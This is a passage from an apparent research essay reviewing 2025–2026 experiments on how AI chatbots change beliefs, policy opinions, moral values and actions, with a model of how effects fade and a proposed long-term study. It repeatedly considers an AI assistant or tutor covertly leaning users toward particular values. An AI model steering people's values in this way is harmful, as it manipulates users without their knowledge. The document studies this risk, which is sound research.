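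The immediate effect has held up in later experiments. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the experiment twice, with 2,193 Americans in total. On a 100-point scale, belief fell by 10.9 points in one group and 14.6 in another, but by only 1.4 among people who chatted about an unrelated topic. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report similar success with beliefs tied to a much older prejudice.

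Belief fell even among people whose friends and relatives mostly agreed with the theory, by 7.3 points more than in the comparison group. This is weak evidence against the idea that families protect people from a persuasive AI, because the 2026 experiments measured belief straight after the chat, before any friend or relative had a chance to argue back.

Changes in people's opinions on policy seem to fade faster. In the 2025 British study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The researchers in the debaters' study went back to 2,782 participants, most of them about ten months after their conversations. The effect of talking to AI had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect on donations had also disappeared when the researchers offered people a new £1 bonus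 four and a half months later.

Reductions in conspiracy belief may last because the evidence against the theories is good, so people who look into them afterwards find more of it. Someone who has changed her mind about immigration will soon hear the other side again. If this is why one effect lasts and the other fades, the effect of an AI promoting an unusual value would probably fade too, unless the AI also controlled what people heard afterwards.

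### Values and conduct

Most of these studies measured opinions about policies or facts. A few from 2026 come closer to values, but their results are mixed.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 Americans to write advice for people facing real dilemmas and to complete a standard questionnaire on what mattered to them in life. Some first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the rest read a fixed text written by AI. The researchers had told the chatbots not to recommend anything or argue for any value, but people who had chatted still put more weight on personal goals, such as getting ahead, relative to their ties to others. The shift was small to moderate, at 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. It had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone worked on without AI.

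Changes in moral judgements lasted longer in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued that they had been too strict about some acts and too lenient about others. Their strict ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 two weeks later. Their lenient ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later, though only 26 people had given any. Ratings of scenarios they had discussed with a neutral chatbot stayed the same.

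This is a small study with an awkward design. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one next time, and the chatbot was also pushing toward milder answers. The neutral scenarios averaged near the middle of the scale, so they would not show this effect. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule the problem out. But participants re-rated the same scenarios they had discussed, so they could have become more forgiving of one manager without caring less about fairness. Their views on how severely to punish the offenders also changed little.

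*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) measured people's general readiness to admit that they might be wrong, rather than their readiness in one scenario. Among 400 participants, a reflective conversation led by AI raised it by about 0.4 standard deviations, and the gain had not faded after 14 days. Most people would be glad to have more humility, so this shows little about how they would respond to a value they disliked.

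In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could change what people do, in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. The AI encouraged people to sign real petitions, which required their name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

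The approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst of eight ways to get them to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An AI that only needed votes or signatures might therefore get them from people who half agreed with it, without changing anyone's values.

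AI's reliance on facts to persuade may also limit how far it can change people's values. *Just the Facts* found that belief in the conspiracy theory fell by only 3.8 points when the AI was told to persuade without evidence or reasoning. Evidence can't settle how much a son owes his ageing father in the way it can settle whether the moon landings were faked. An AI can still change beliefs that bear on such a question, for example by telling the son that old people are happier living alone.

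### Why a hundred conversations do not make a hundred points

These results can be multiplied across repeated conversations only if the effects don't fade, the AI never runs out of things to say and nobody argues against it. Suppose an assistant talks to a woman once a week about whether grown children should live near their parents, and each conversation moves her view by one point on a 100-point scale. Under those conditions, 100 weeks of conversations would move her from one end of the scale to the other.

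Fading makes the most difference. If a fifth of the accumulated change disappears each week, about 41 per cent of any one shift is left after four weeks, which is close to what the 2025 study found after a month. The total then settles at:

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 points.

After that, each conversation only replaces what has faded since the last one.

But at that rate almost nothing would be left after ten months, whereas in the debaters' study about a seventh of the AI's effect remained. Perhaps part of each shift is permanent. The table gives the total under several simplified assumptions.

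| Assumption | Shift after 100 weekly conversations |
|---|---|
| Nothing fades, runs out or meets an answer | 100 points |
| A fifth fades each week | 5 points |
| A seventh of each shift is permanent, and a fifth of the rest fades each week | 19 points |
| Nothing fades, but the AI's arguments are worth 10 points in all, and each conversation uses up a tenth of what is left | 10 points |
| Nothing fades, but her family moves her back half a point a week | 50 points |
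| A fifth fades each week and her family moves her back half a point | 2.5 points |

The answer could also be higher than a simple sum of fading shifts, because she might come to trust the assistant more over time, or make new friends who share her new opinion and reinforce it. Hackenburg and his co-authors call for experiments on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect, because their debaters' study can't show whether they do.

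A total effect of five points would also last only as long as the conversations continued. In the historical cases, an effect like that would count as a failure once the regime fell, but people who use an assistant every day may never stop, so the effect may persist.

### How the experiments differ from a real attempt

The people in these studies agreed to take part, and researchers usually paid them to read what the AI wrote. Outside a study, many would have stopped reading. The studies also used issues on which people's minds were fairly easy to change. For part of the 2025 study, the researchers chose issues on which public opinion was not already near one extreme. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, GPT-4's advantage over humans was no longer statistically clear on topics where people held strong opinions. The results therefore probably exaggerate how much AI could change the values most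 central to someone's life.

Other differences have the opposite effect. The participants were adults with settled opinions, whereas the Nazis and the East German Communists concentrated on children. Contact lasted minutes instead of years. Afterwards, participants could read whatever they liked and talk to anyone, which people under those governments could not do. The AI models in the earlier studies were also much less capable than today's.

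Participants in the experiments also did not risk losing a university place, as young East German churchgoers did, so persuasion studies alone do not test what an AI in charge of school admissions could do. These differences are large, and some could make the experiments overstate AI's effect while others could make them understate it. The experiments therefore do not set an upper or lower limit on how much AI could change a whole population's values.

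### A better test

A more useful study would spend at least a year following people who already use an assistant every day. Researchers would randomly give some of them a version that leans slightly towards one value, such as staying close to family over getting ahead at work, and give others the same assistant without the lean. A third group could use the leaning version alongside a rival that leans the other way, to show how much competition protects people.

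The researchers would measure values with a broad questionnaire, preferably sent by a different organisation so that participants would not connect it with the assistant. They would also record behaviour, such as how often participants visited their parents or whether they turned down a job in another city. The most important measurements would come after the leaning stopped, perhaps at one month, six months and two years. Interviews with partners and parents could show whether the family had noticed and pushed back, or had started to change too.

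The study would have to be large, because the lasting effect might be small. Suppose people's answers typically differ by about 25 points, and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a two-point effect. By a standard rule of thumb, each group needs:

16 × 25² ÷ 2² = 2,500 people.

If a third dropped out along the way, the researchers would have to recruit 3,750 for each group.

Some studies from 2026 include parts of this design. *Talk2AI* (2026) is the closest to it in testing repeated contact. It followed 770 Italian adults who each discussed one topic with the same AI model in four sessions over four weeks, and it measured persuasion each time. But the topics were climate change, anxiety about maths and health misinformation, and someone might have hundreds of conversations with an assistant in a year, not four. Rahman and colleagues measured broad values but saw people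 only once. The debaters' study measured views after ten months, but only on policies.

The full study would also be hard to justify ethically. An ethics committee would be right to object to secretly changing how much people care about their parents. Researchers could ask permission to influence one of several values without saying which, but people who agreed might be unusually open to change or unusually watchful. Researchers could also work with values that participants wanted to strengthen, but they would then learn little about how people resist unwanted influence. Giving children a slanted tutor for ten years as an experiment would be unacceptable.

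For children, researchers will probably have to rely on natural experiments, as they did with divided Germany. If neighbouring school districts bought different AI tutors, or a company changed its assistant's character on a known date, researchers could compare the children who grew up with each version. They would need survey answers from the children and their parents from before the schools started using the tutors, and someone would have to start collecting these before knowing which districts would be useful to compare.
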